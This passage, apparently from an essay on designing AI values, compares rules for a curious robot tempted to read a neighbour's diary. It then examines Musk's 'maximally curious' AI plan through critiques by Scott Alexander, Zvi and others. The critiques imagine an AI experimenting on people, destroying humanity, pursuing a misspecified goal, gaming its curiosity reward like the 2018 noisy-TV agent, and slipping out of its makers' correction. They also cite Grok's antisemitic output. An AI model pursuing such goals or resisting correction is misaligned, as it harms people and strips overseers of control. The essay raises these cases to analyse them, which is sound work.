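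Under a prohibition, the robot may not open the diary whether it is worth 9 points or 9,000, which is much closer to how most people think of their neighbours' diaries. But it is hard to say what the rule should forbid. A rule against opening things doesn't cover overhearing a call or deducing an illness from a pharmacy bag. If the rule forbids learning private facts by any means, the robot will break it by accident every day. Manson's cases suggest forbidding attempts to learn private facts instead. The designer could leave private facts out of the calculation, so that finding one is worth nothing and the robot has no reason to go back to the hospital corridor. But the robot would also have no reason to avoid the diary if it were looking for a lost receipt in the same drawer, so it would still need a rule against opening the diary.

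Asking for consent lets people decide. The neighbour may be happy to name her price, just as the patients wanted someone to ask about their symptoms. But asking can itself be wrong, as in Tony's restaurant case, because a question can reveal to bystanders what the asker already knows. An agent rewarded for answers also has a reason to keep asking until people say yes, so it has to stop when they refuse. And people who depend on the asker, as patients depend on their doctors, may not feel free to refuse.

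Manson's police officer helps to compare these corrections. Suppose that searching Jerry's house is worth 500 points, because it might solve a murder.

| Rule | Diary worth 9, neighbour refuses | Diary worth 20, neighbour refuses | Diary worth 9, neighbour agrees | Search worth 500, suspect missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information alone | Reads | Reads | Reads | Searches |
| Price of 12 | Leaves it | Reads | Leaves it | Searches |
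| Prohibition | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Doesn't search |
| Consent | Leaves it | Leaves it | Reads | Doesn't search |

Consent seems to give the right answer in every case except the officer's, where nobody can ask Jerry, and where he would refuse if he were guilty. Weighing the officer's purpose against the harm gives the right answer there, since Manson says that the purpose arguably justifies the search. The worry is that an officer who overestimated the importance of his own case would always conclude that the search was justified.

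In many countries, an officer has to persuade a judge before searching a home. The judge makes the same comparison as the officer, but has no stake in solving the case. A designer could apply this arrangement to the robot, which would open private things only if the person concerned agreed, or if someone who is accountable and doesn't stand to gain gave permission. The owner couldn't give that permission, because he would gain the 9 points. Permission to search is also limited to its purpose, so the officer who learns of Jerry's cancer while looking for clues may not tell the neighbours.

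### A "maximally curious" AI

The arguments so far assume that an agent needs something besides curiosity to treat people well. Elon Musk has suggested that curiosity might be enough. When he launched his AI company xAI in July 2023, he said it would build an artificial general intelligence "with the overarching purpose of just trying to understand the universe" (Fortune, 2023). He thought a "maximally curious" AI would favour humanity because a world with humanity is more interesting than one without it, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which requires someone to decide whose morality to use.

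In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Scott Alexander writes that he feels "deep affection for this plan" but thinks that it would be dangerous if it worked, and that it wouldn't work. He argues that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or make half of humanity happy and keep the other half miserable as a control group. Even if it found happy people interesting, it would eventually know all about them and could move on, just as scientists have sometimes made colonies of contented rats to see what would happen and then gone back to other experiments.

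A bonus based on visit counts would fade in the same way, so the hundredth happy society would earn much less than the first. Alexander's examples also show that unrestrained curiosity is worst for whatever most interests the curious. For example, the slaves in Plutarch's market would have been better off if the visitors had found them uninteresting.

Alexander's other objection is that rewarding an AI for acting curious may not give it the intended goal. Suppose that Musk rewards an AI whenever it does something curious, and it uncovers Mayan cities in the jungles of Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune and passes every test. Its actual goal might still be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Or it might value complexity as information theory measures it, in which case it would prefer random noise to people.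 Alexander suspects that for most formal definitions of curiosity, something boring satisfies the definition better than anything interesting does. This had already happened with prediction error in 2018, when the agent kept changing channels on its television.

Alexander adds that an AI that follows orders is easier to correct. Its makers can tell it to be curious, then tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people. If they make curiosity its ultimate goal, they may lose that control. This argument seems sound against an AI whose only goal is curiosity, which is what "maximally" suggests. It doesn't count against giving an AI some curiosity among other aims, and Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal as long as it isn't the whole plan.

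Musk still held much the same view in February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned him about it. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops. If it wiped people out, he said, it would gain only a tiny number of extra, identical robots and lose everything it could have learned from us. Patel replied that people may be more interesting than rocks, but not more interesting than whatever an AI could make from the same atoms, such as a million different kinds of robot. He also pointed out that Soviet and Nazi physicists sought the truth about physics while serving terrible governments. Musk answered that his claims are "only probabilities" and that it is better to try than not to try.

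thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, objects that Musk runs together two different goals, understanding the universe and observing as many interesting things as possible. If an AI only wants to know where humanity is going, the easiest way to find out is to make sure that the answer is "nowhere". If it wants interesting things to watch, it may keep people alive and change them in ways they would hate. Both versions fail for want of restraint. Musk may be right that curiosity gives an AI some reason to keep people in existence, but it gives no reason to treat them well or leave them alone.

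The company has mostly emphasized truth. xAI's *Our Mission* says the company wants to advance "our collective understanding of the universe", and SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe*, published under the company's newer name, says its chatbot Grok is designed "to maximize truth and objectivity". The 2026 prospectus for SpaceX's share sale, quoted in Open Magazine's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Files for Historic IPO, Reveals Massive AI Spending*, promises "a truth-seeking artificial intelligence". But an AI that seeks the truth still needs restraint, since John also learns true things by reading his neighbours' letters.

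*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, claims that the plan has already misfired because nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the desires they want. After xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This supports Alexander's point that designers don't always get the goal they aim for, but it is weaker evidence about curiosity, because xAI had instructed Grok on what to say, not rewarded it for finding things out.

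Musk still recommends curiosity. According to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview broadcast on October 20, he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that the most important principles for a safe AI are to seek the truth and to be curious about everything in the universe. In another interview, broadcast on December 1 and also published in Chinese on Huxiu, he suggested that an AI could aim to maximize humanity's freedom of action. That aim would give an AI a reason not to keep people in tanks, even if it could learn a lot by doing so. But it would protect Jerry's diary only if the AI counted keeping a secret as a freedom people should have.
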